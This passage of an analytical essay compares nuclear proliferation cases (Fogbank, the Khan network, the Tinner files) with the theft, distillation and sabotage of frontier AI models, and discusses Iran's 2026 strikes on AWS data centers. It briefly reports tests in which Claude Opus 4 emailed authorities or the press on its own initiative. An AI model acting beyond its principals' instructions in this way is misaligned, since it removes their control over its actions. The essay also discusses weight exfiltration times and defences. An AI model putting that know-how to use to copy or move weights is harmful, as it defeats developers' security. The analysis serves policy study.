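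The United States has experienced this on a small scale. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish a submarine warhead that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank, which its factory had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the factory had kept few records and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Trouble making Fogbank delayed the warhead by about a year. Los Alamos later found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

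But the engineers did learn to make Fogbank again. Unlike the first team, a team that rebuilds a skill knows the thing can be done and roughly how, so it can skip most of the dead ends. It usually also has some records and old samples to compare its work with, and better instruments and computers. A few remaining veterans can train many newcomers at once.

MacKenzie and Spinardi were describing the loss of a whole generation of designers, but assassinations usually leave colleagues, students and laboratories behind. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament requires unraveling the materials, skills and institutions together, and letting tacit knowledge erode. Taiwan came closer to that than Iran has. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan's program is unlikely to return, partly because the people who ran it are no longer in place, although Taiwan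 could rebuild it with several years of effort.

### Who can train a frontier model

In May 2025 Reuters reported estimates of the number of elite AI researchers that ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand, because people disagree about whom to count. Many people can train an ordinary model, but far fewer can decide what to try on a very large one. This takes judging whether a trick that helps a small model will still help one a hundred times bigger, or whether a strange result comes from the data, the code or a faulty chip. Few people get to practice this, because a big run ties up so many chips.

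But developers write much of this skill into software. When Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B on about a thousand chips, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, according to Meta's 2022 paper. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16 times as many chips, and its staff rarely had to step in because software did most of what the OPT-175B engineers had done by hand. A newcomer could use that software without having lived through the earlier failures.

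AI researchers also get feedback much faster than weapon designers, who could rarely test a bomb even before the testing moratoriums. An AI team can run hundreds of small experiments in a week. Fast feedback makes lost skills easier to recover, as long as the team still has chips.

OpenAI lost a group of senior people around the end of 2020, when the founders of Anthropic left. They included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, its best model at the time. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic soon became one of its main competitors. The departures probably hurt OpenAI somewhat, but their clearest effect was to create a second company with the same skills.

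### Hiring, visas and travel limits

A government that wants to take skilled people from a rival AI project can offer them a job and a visa, which is legal and much cheaper than sabotage. Companies constantly hire from their rivals. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The departures did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-5 that August.

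Many of these researchers come from China. Seven of the first 11 hires that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named for the laboratory earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at one in 2025.

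China's own supply of AI researchers has grown, though. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University studied about 200 researchers credited on papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that reasoned through problems step by step, four months after OpenAI had shown one and kept its methods private. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models, which may have helped. Like a team rebuilding a lost skill, DeepSeek also knew that what it was attempting was possible.

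American visa policy has worked against recruitment. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions filed for people abroad under the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The following month, China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. The United States had already lost the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China in the 1950s, after accusing him of communist sympathies, holding him under partial house arrest for five years and then letting him leave. He went on to lead China's missile program.

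China has tried to keep its AI experts at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that the travelers might reveal secrets or be arrested and used as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans and brief officials afterwards. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while regulators examined its sale to Meta. These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources and describe pressure on selected people rather than a general ban.

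Such limits make recruitment harder, but they can't reliably stop an informant, and they may make some researchers want to leave. Taiwan barred its military officials from traveling without permission, but Chang left anyway after four years of meeting the CIA in his own city.

### Informants inside AI companies

An informant could tell a government what satellites can't detect, such as what a data center's chips are doing and what the company's leaders intend. MAIM depends on this kind of knowledge.

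Frontier companies employ thousands of people from many countries, and some are already worried about the technology. An employee with Chang's motives might go to the press or his own government before a foreign one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Reporting to a domestic government might be the safest version of the Taiwan case, since that government also has legal power over the company. But it would not reassure a rival country, which would have to trust that government to act.

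A foreign government with an informant in an AI company would still need leverage to act on what it learned. Chang's evidence mattered because the United States could then demand inspections and get them. If China got similar evidence about an American company, it could threaten to restrict trade, for instance in the rare earth metals whose supply it dominates, but it couldn't send specialists to watch the chips being shut off. It might also hesitate to reveal what it knew, since an accusation detailed enough to convince Washington could expose the informant. The CIA had to get Chang out of Taiwan for much the same reason.

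### If AI does the research

These lessons assume that a project needs its people. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number, and it measures a share of tasks, which isn't the same as a share of progress.

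Suppose that 26 percent is right and that a company loses a tenth of its researchers. If the work led by AI carried on unaffected, the company would lose a tenth of the other 74 percent:

0.10 × 0.74 = 7.4 percent

That is only slightly better than losing 10 percent. If AI led 90 percent of the work, the same loss of staff would slow the company by 1 percent. But if every AI-led project has to wait for a person to choose its goal or check its result, losing a tenth of those people could still slow the whole company by a tenth.

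Partial automation could make some individuals more important. A company in which 50 people direct a huge number of AI agents depends more on each person than a company with 2,000 researchers does. Those 50 would be obvious targets for recruiters or assassins. Over time, though, the agents could help train replacements, and a record of everything the agents had tried would preserve much of the knowledge that a company now loses when an employee resigns.

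A smaller staff also means fewer potential informants, so a secret project with a few dozen carefully chosen people would be harder to penetrate. Chang was one of many who knew about Taiwan's program, and Albright and Stricker believe that other spies informed the Americans in the 1970s. The AI agents might leak as well. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions told it to act boldly. A government running a secret project would presumably train this behavior out and worry more about a rival stealing the agents' records.

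As automation advances, killing or hiring away researchers should therefore delay a project less. Chips should matter more because they run the agents that replace the staff. AI has not yet replaced the staff, at 26 percent under human supervision.

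## The Khan network: copied designs compared with copied model weights

Pakistan based its first uranium enrichment plant on documents that Abdul Qadeer Khan copied at work. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch laboratory that did research for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power reactors. Within a week his employers let him visit the consortium's plant at Almelo, although he had no clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), the Almelo plant's operator asked Khan late that year to translate German documents on two advanced centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days.

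Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan because he kept asking about things outside his job. A colleague who reported him lost his own job. In December 1975 Khan suddenly left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list of suppliers was probably as useful as the drawings, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. American officials, who wanted to see what Khan would do, twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him.

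Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had enough for a weapon. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won on appeal because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors dropped the case, partly because they had no way to get the documents back.

### From buying to selling

Khan had built a network of foreign suppliers to get around export controls. In the mid-1980s he began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services apparently missed the change. He sold the surplus. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 parts and assemblies. Its IR-1 centrifuge, the fragile machine that Stuxnet later attacked, is a copy of the P-1 that Khan sold. He also sold to North Korea. In 1990 he seems to have offered Iraq a bomb design, but the Iraqis suspected a sting.

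Libya placed the network's largest order. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, by Albright and Hinderstein, describes it as a complete enrichment plant that could have produced enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. The plant needed 10,000 centrifuges with roughly 100 parts each, or about a million parts. A Malaysian factory made aluminum components, Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that moves uranium gas in and out of the centrifuges. The network sent the goods to Dubai under false paperwork and repackaged them for Libya.

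The network also gave Libya plans, which Pakistan had obtained in the early 1980s, for a warhead that China tested in 1966. Someone had written on them that "Munir's bomb would be bigger", apparently a dig at Munir Khan, who led a rival Pakistani weapons program.

### The BBC China

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. On October 4, 2003, the German cargo ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on its way to Libya. Officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, the containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory.

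The United States and Britain kept the seizure secret and used it in talks with Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The cargo let them show how much they knew without exposing their informants. Libya renounced its program on December 19. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, agrees with George Tenet, then the CIA director, that intelligence "was the key". But Libya had begun the talks that March, so the seizure strengthened a negotiation that was already under way.

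The seizure stopped only part of the supply. The Malaysian factory was making about 15 percent of the parts meant for Libya. In March 2004 another container from the BBC China reached Libya with more centrifuge parts, and Gaddafi's government reported it. The Libyans warned that other orders might still arrive, but the deliveries no longer mattered because Libya had given up its nuclear weapons program.

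### Why Libya never built a working plant

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's final account of Libya's program, covers about two decades of dealings with Khan. Libya turned down his first offer in 1984 because it lacked the people and industry for it. It signed a deal around 1991, but much of the equipment stayed in Dubai after the UN imposed an embargo on Libya. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more.

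Libya did not run a single centrifuge successfully until October 2000. Its engineers then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. It never put uranium into any of its centrifuges, although it had bought about two tonnes of uranium gas.

Parts for the 10,000 more advanced machines started arriving in bulk in December 2002, but without the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. The South African company had tried to make the steel rotors and failed. Libya told the IAEA that it had done nothing with the warhead plans. The agency found no sign of weapons work and concluded that Libya couldn't have made the warhead components.

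Libya had paid at least $100 million for all this. When the CIA mentioned that estimate, the Libyans said they thought they had paid $200 million. American analysts had sometimes treated what Libya bought as evidence of what it could build.

How close Libya came is still in dispute. RUSI's commentary cites weak state capacity and the difficulty of passing on, along with the equipment, the kind of tacit knowledge that the Taiwanese and Iranian scientists had. Much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if the network had survived, because Khan's people had promised continuing technical help and supplied a workshop for making parts. Their estimate assumes somebody would have solved the rotor problem.

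Khan's other customers, Iran and North Korea, did much better. Both had engineers and factories that could use what he sold. Iran started with drawings and samples and has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge. Khan is believed to have given North Korea about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, and in 2010 North Korea showed an American visitor a plant that appeared to have 2,000 running. Both countries also bought a lot of equipment on their own, so it isn't clear how much of their progress came from his help, though Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably wouldn't have mastered enrichment without the network.

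### The files in Switzerland

The IAEA put Libya's bomb plans under seal and sent them out of the country, and the United States shipped the centrifuge equipment to Tennessee. The network's computer files were much harder to collect. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized files from Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who worked with Khan, and his sons Marco and Urs. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) reports that the files held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data, including designs for smaller and more sophisticated warheads than Libya's. Albright thought these designs would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to fit a warhead on a missile.

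The CIA had already pressed the Tinners into working as informants, probably in 2003, but they apparently never mentioned the warhead designs, the network's most dangerous files.

On November 14, 2007, the Swiss cabinet decided to destroy the files, and the IAEA supervised their destruction. President Pascal Couchepin announced this six months later, saying the government wanted to prevent terrorists from getting them. In Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*, he also says that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them. A diplomat quoted by Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, scoffed that a country able to protect all those bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008) relays a New York Times report that the United States had urged the destruction, mainly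 to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA.

Even the Swiss government did not at first destroy all of its own copies. At the end of 2008, federal prosecutors found some in their archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file* adds that the cabinet had copied the most sensitive documents before destroying the originals. The government replaced the dangerous passages with filler text so the prosecution could continue, and destroyed the copies after the court's judgments became final.

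Nobody could do the same for copies elsewhere. Crail writes that investigators reportedly found the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it. In Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*, Khan denies that he or Pakistan had anything to do with the Tinners' files. It is unclear whether Iran or North Korea got them.

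### Why weights are easier to use than a design

Engineers with a centrifuge drawing still have to make the rotor, but a stolen weights file needs no manufacturing. A thief who loads it onto suitable chips gets the same answers as the developer's customers. The thief also needs software to run the model and a description of its structure. Free software already runs many common kinds of model, though an unusual design could take some work.

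The file is also small enough to move quickly. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is about one terabyte, or 8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and an ordinary data center link carries 10 gigabits per second:

8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes

That is about a thousand times as much data as the Tinners had, but it still fits on a wallet-sized drive. American and Italian officials could intercept the BBC China because the parts spent weeks moving between Malaysia, Dubai and the Mediterranean. Nobody is likely to organize an interception in 14 minutes. The American officials who wanted to keep watching Khan also had years to change their minds.

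The size of the file does help the defender. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same file would take almost ten days to leave, and somebody might notice. A cap would not stop an employee with access to the hardware from copying the file onto a drive. Anthropic did not claim that its new protections would stop the most capable states.

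### How much theft has already happened

The most alarming claims about stolen weights come from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the Washington consultancy Gladstone AI. In it, unnamed insiders at leading American developers say that states were regularly stealing the weights of top models during the firm's earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024. One researcher said colleagues joked that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab. Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, so it has some interest in the subject looking urgent, and outsiders can't check anonymous claims. But a government that had stolen weights would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence against the claims.

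Harris and Harris also told TIME that intruders stole intellectual property in one attack on an American company's AI data center, but they did not name the company. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a former OpenAI researcher's account of two flaws that would have let attackers steal weights, one of which stayed unfixed for months after staff reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Harris and Harris accept that most developers have improved their security somewhat but think it remains far too weak to stop a state.

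RAND researchers reached a milder version of the same conclusion in 2024. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into buildings, and judged that protecting models from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

The best public example of leaked model weights is Meta's LLaMA, and no government was involved. In February 2023 Meta offered the models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The Swiss government had similar trouble containing the Tinner files, but anyone who downloaded LLaMA could use it immediately.

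### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only an account, although most companies forbid customers to distill their models.

In 2023 Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small LLaMA model into a passable assistant for less than $600. Berkeley researchers then tested such imitations and found that they picked up the stronger model's style but closed little of the gap in ability. DeepSeek had more success in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own reasoning model, to make several smaller models much better at mathematics and programming. These models already had considerable general ability, and the examples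 taught them how to work through hard problems. American developers have tried to prevent this kind of copying by hiding most of their models' step-by-step reasoning.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and its accusation doesn't establish how much they gained. A company cannot completely prevent distillation while it sells access, because a distiller's questions can look much like a customer's.

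Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, and many of the best now come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. Outsiders can only compare models they can test, so the gap would be wider if American companies had much better models they hadn't released. A model can also score well on standard tests and do worse on unfamiliar work.

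Delaney counted MAIM as successful if it delayed American AI by at least six months. If open-weight developers were four months behind and kept up their pace, they would pass the point where the American project had stopped before that project could resume. The attack would have held back one company while the same capability became publicly available. The open-weight developers might also slow down, though, if they had been learning from the model that the attack took away.

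### Sabotage when the model has a backup

Suppose an attacker destroyed the data center where a developer was training the model in the earlier example. A checkpoint of an unfinished model is larger than the finished weights because the training software keeps extra numbers for every parameter. Checkpoints commonly use 12 bytes per parameter, which would make this one about 12.6 terabytes. The same 10-gigabit link could copy it to another site in under three hours. A developer that sent checkpoints continuously would lose at most about six hours of training, because the latest complete copy could date from the start of the previous transfer. It would also lose the chips, and it could not resume training until it found others.

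Israel's raid on Al Kibar ended Syria's only reactor project. To end an AI project by destroying its model weights, an attacker would have to find every copy, and a developer can hide copies in many places. A cyberattack to delete the weights has the same problem if one copy is on a disconnected disk.

Each backup is another file that a thief could take. Developers can encrypt the backups, but they must then keep the keys somewhere safe that would survive an attack on the main site. Backups would also make it harder to verify a peaceful settlement. American specialists could watch Taiwan fill its plutonium plant with concrete, but if a government agreed to abandon a dangerous model, inspectors who watched it delete the file would know only that one copy was gone.

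Stealing a model has quite different effects from sabotaging it. The victim of a theft still has its model and can keep improving it, but loses some or all of its lead. The thief gains a product that may have cost billions of dollars to make, whereas the United States and Israel gained no uranium by breaking centrifuges at Natanz.

The prospect of stealing a model gives a state that is behind a reason to leave the leader alone for a while, since bombing the leader's data center early would destroy the project it hoped to copy. Former intelligence officials and other security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China waits until an American developer is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, and then sabotages the developer in a deniable way while Chinese companies finish the work. Sabotage would be most attractive just after a successful theft, when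 the victim might not yet know about the theft.

Ideas also leak, and they are much smaller than a weights file. An employee can remember a training method and take it to his next job. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Other ideas spread without theft because researchers publish a lot.

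Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, though their range ran from five months to fourteen. At the middle estimate, a developer that got hold of a year's worth of a rival's methods could match the rival's earlier results with much less compute:

2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 times less

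Ideas would therefore matter most to a country short of chips. They would also survive an attack on the company that had them first, because its former employees and its rivals would already know some of them.

### The thief still needs chips

The one-terabyte model has to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 14 of them, and in practice the thief would use two standard servers with 16 chips in total. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could obtain these.

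An intelligence recursion would take far more chips. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If each copy had its own 16 chips, they would need 160,000 in total, roughly a ninth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The real number could be much lower, because one set of chips can usually handle many requests at once, or much higher, if each copy had to think a hundred times faster than a person. The copies would also need chips for their experiments.

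A chip-poor state that stole the best model could therefore use it for hacking or weapons research but would struggle to run it for a whole economy or train its successor. It might rent chips abroad through a front company, as Khan's network bought parts, but a seller would have to provide a great deal of computing time without checking who the customer was. Libya had the drawings for 10,000 centrifuges but got only one to work, whereas a state with stolen weights could run some copies on even a small stock of chips, and more with each chip it added.

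## Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers: attacking infrastructure that civilians use

A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes, but the chips that run them sit in large buildings that are hard to hide. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented time that a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centers of this kind.

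Iran was retaliating against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases after the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28. It wasn't trying to stop an AI project, so the strikes reveal little about whether states would sabotage a rival's AI. Unlike the nuclear cases, they do show what happens when a state attacks a building that many unrelated customers depend on.

### How two hits broke a system built to survive one

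AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are some distance apart and each contain one or more data centers. A customer who runs the same program in several zones should hardly notice if one zone fails.

On the afternoon of March 1, local time, objects hit a data center in one of Amazon's three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. Amazon's first notices to customers, which the outage tracker IsDown copied word for word in *Increased Error Rates* (2026), described "a localized power issue". Amazon steered most traffic to the other two zones, and customers who were already using several zones kept running.

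About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power and a zone in Bahrain went down at almost the same time. It was the morning of March 2 in the Gulf but still the evening of March 1 in Seattle, where Amazon is based, which may be why published accounts disagree about the date. Amazon first blamed drones about 36 hours after the trouble began.

The loss of the second UAE zone did far more harm than the loss of the first. Amazon had designed its main storage service to withstand the loss of one zone, but not two, so customers now had trouble saving and retrieving files. They couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged zone. Amazon's control panel, which they needed to move their work elsewhere, was failing too. By March 3 customers could retrieve newly saved files, but full access to older ones had to wait for repairs to the buildings.

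### From hours to never

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery was "multiple hours away" |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | "Prolonged", because of the physical damage |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | It could not restore Bahrain or one of the UAE zones |

The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* covers the September notice, which Reuters reported first. Amazon promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Another tracker, Pingoru, lists the Bahrain outage as resolved on April 21 in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), but Amazon's later notices contradict that.

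According to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group, Iran damaged AWS sites in Bahrain again in March and April. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. In the UAE, the September notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* lists all three zones as affected, including the one that had worked normally in early March.

The length of the outage is a poor measure of how long one attack can disable a data center. Amazon was working in a war zone, where it had to consider the safety of its staff and the risk that drones would hit a repaired building again. It also hasn't said how many servers it lost.

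### How the customers fared

An unnamed source told Reuters that financial institutions were among the affected customers. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's digital platform and mobile app were unavailable, which the bank attributed to a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

Some companies recovered quickly. Kong, whose software manages traffic between programs, was restoring its Middle East service in another region on March 2 and had a limited version running the same day, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). However, customers of the database company MongoDB who used Bahrain could neither run their databases nor move them, and MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* offered no way to recover data that existed only there.

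Amazon says most of its Bahrain customers had moved to other regions before the April outage. In September it said it had exhausted every option for recovering what the others still had there.

Overall, customers could move their work more easily than Amazon could repair its buildings. In *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026), the Associated Press noted that the strikes caused only local disruption, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. That report dates from the first days, but the disruption stayed local, and the lasting losses fell on people whose data was stored only in the Gulf.

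### What the sites were running

There is no public report that the strikes stopped a large AI training run. IsDown's list of disrupted services includes Amazon SageMaker, which customers use to build and train models, so some smaller training jobs probably failed. The UAE's biggest AI site, Stargate UAE, had not opened yet.

Military use is harder to establish. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said the data centers supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the sites did military work or whether the attacks had hindered any military. Cloud companies must keep American military data in the United States or on American bases unless they get special authorization. Researchers at the legal website Just Security, quoted by Georgia Tech, knew of no such authorization for the Gulf.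 The Emirati or Bahraini armed forces may still have been customers.

American and Israeli forces may have attacked data centers too. SMEX relays reports that they struck at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

After the March strikes, Iran began naming other companies as targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in four countries on Iran's target list, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Around the start of April, Telegram channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies as potential targets (The Express Tribune, *Big Tech targets in Iran war*, 2026).

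Iran then threatened Stargate UAE in a video. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 are building the site with other partners. DataCenterNews quotes an Iranian general promising "complete and utter annihilation" and says the IRGC had not singled out a specific facility before. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), the threat was to attack the site if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

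Iran's threat against the AI site resembles the threats in MAIM more closely than the March strikes do, because Iran named both the target and the act that would trigger an attack. But the trigger had nothing to do with AI. Iran wanted to protect its electricity supply, and it threatened the site because the site was expensive, American-backed and within range.

Stargate UAE is designed to draw one gigawatt and cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters figure that TechSpot cites. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was targeted by Iran during the war.

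In September Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported that the UAE was quietly redesigning the five-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Straits Times). The new plan would replace most of the campus with a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground construction and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to be remote and unfortified so that each side stays vulnerable, but an ordinary war pushed the UAE toward fortification.

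### One owner or many users

No bank or hospital stopped working when Stuxnet broke Iran's centrifuges or when Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and few people outside the two programs had reason to complain.

An attack on a commercial data center involves many more governments. The owner may be American, the data center may be in the UAE, and the customers may be from anywhere, including the attacker's own country. A company in Shanghai that sells abroad might well rent foreign servers, and a Chinese strike on those servers could halt its business for a while.

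Nuclear energy also has civilian users, but attackers can often identify the civilian facilities and spare them, for example by bombing an enrichment plant but not a power station. They can't make that distinction with AI chips, because the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Even a site built for training may have several tenants, as Colossus 2 does.

Data centers lack one protection that nuclear sites have. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, as Israel feared in Syria, and the laws of war give nuclear power stations special protection for that reason. A burning data center endangers the people in it and perhaps its neighbors, but it won't cause years of radioactive contamination.

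### The law of armed conflict

International law has no category for "dual-use" objects, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin stress in the *Yale Law Journal*. Every object is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. Under the standard definition, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran and the United States never ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally treat this definition as binding on all states.

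Suppose an army rents a tenth of the servers in a data center, and banks and a hospital network rent the rest. If the army uses its servers to choose targets, the building probably makes an effective contribution to military action. An attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians may not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions, such as choosing a method that would achieve the same thing with less harm to civilians.

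Whether destroying a data center offers a definite military advantage depends partly on how easily the army can move its computing elsewhere. Kong had a limited service running in another region within a day. If the army can do the same, destroying the building gains the attacker very little, and the attack is harder to justify.

Many lawyers hold that a whole building becomes a military objective once an army uses part of it, and that its civilian tenants matter only when the attacker weighs proportionality. Others would require the attacker to assess each separable part of the building on its own. Hathaway and colleagues argue that attacks on dual-use objects have blurred the line between military and civilian objects and put civilians in great danger. They write that most accounts of the practice begin with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power grid.

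Lawyers also disagree about which harms count. The proportionality rule lists civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and a day without mobile banking is none of these. If a hospital loses its records and patients die, many lawyers would count those deaths as long as the attacker could foresee them, but foreseeing them requires knowing who rents which servers. Putting the data center in a desert protects people from the blast, but not patients who depend on its servers. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) illustrates how far the effects can reach with a 2021 fire at OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg, France, which took millions of websites offline.

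The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most other countries. It counts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil sold to pay for weapons. A government that took this view could argue that a profitable AI company was a legitimate target because of the taxes it paid or the growth it produced. The IRGC's list of 18 companies went further, since it named whole firms rather than particular buildings with a military use.

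It isn't clear how these rules apply to the Gulf strikes, because outsiders know too little about the data centers' customers. Under the 1977 protocol, attackers in doubt must presume that a normally civilian object is civilian, though the United States disputes that this rule binds everyone. Iran has not published evidence of military use.

### Attacking a training run in peacetime

The Gulf strikes took place during a war. Just Security treats Iran as in an armed conflict with both the UAE and Bahrain, so the rules on wartime targets applied. A state that bombed a rival's data center in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all. The UN Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and neither was preparing fuel for the reactor that Israel bombed in Iraq in 1981. The Security Council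 unanimously condemned that raid.

If the two countries were already at war, the attacker could argue that the model's purpose was military. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) notes that an object can qualify as a military objective by its purpose as well as its present use, and lawyers usually take purpose to mean intended future use. The attacker could use this argument against a developer that had agreed to supply its next model to an army.

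Under the 1977 protocol, the military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct", and the official commentary explains that this excludes advantages that would appear only in the long term. People who expect superintelligence to bring world dominance would say that stopping it is worth almost any harm to civilians. The advantage they have in mind is hard to call concrete and direct, because it depends on what an unfinished model might do later.

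None of this would necessarily stop a frightened government, but it would affect how allies and neutral countries react, and so how much an attack would hurt the attacker.

### How exposed large sites are

Commercial data centers have fences, guards and cameras to stop intruders. In a passage quoted by Small Wars Journal, Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, describes them as "large, relatively fragile" and lacking their own air defenses.

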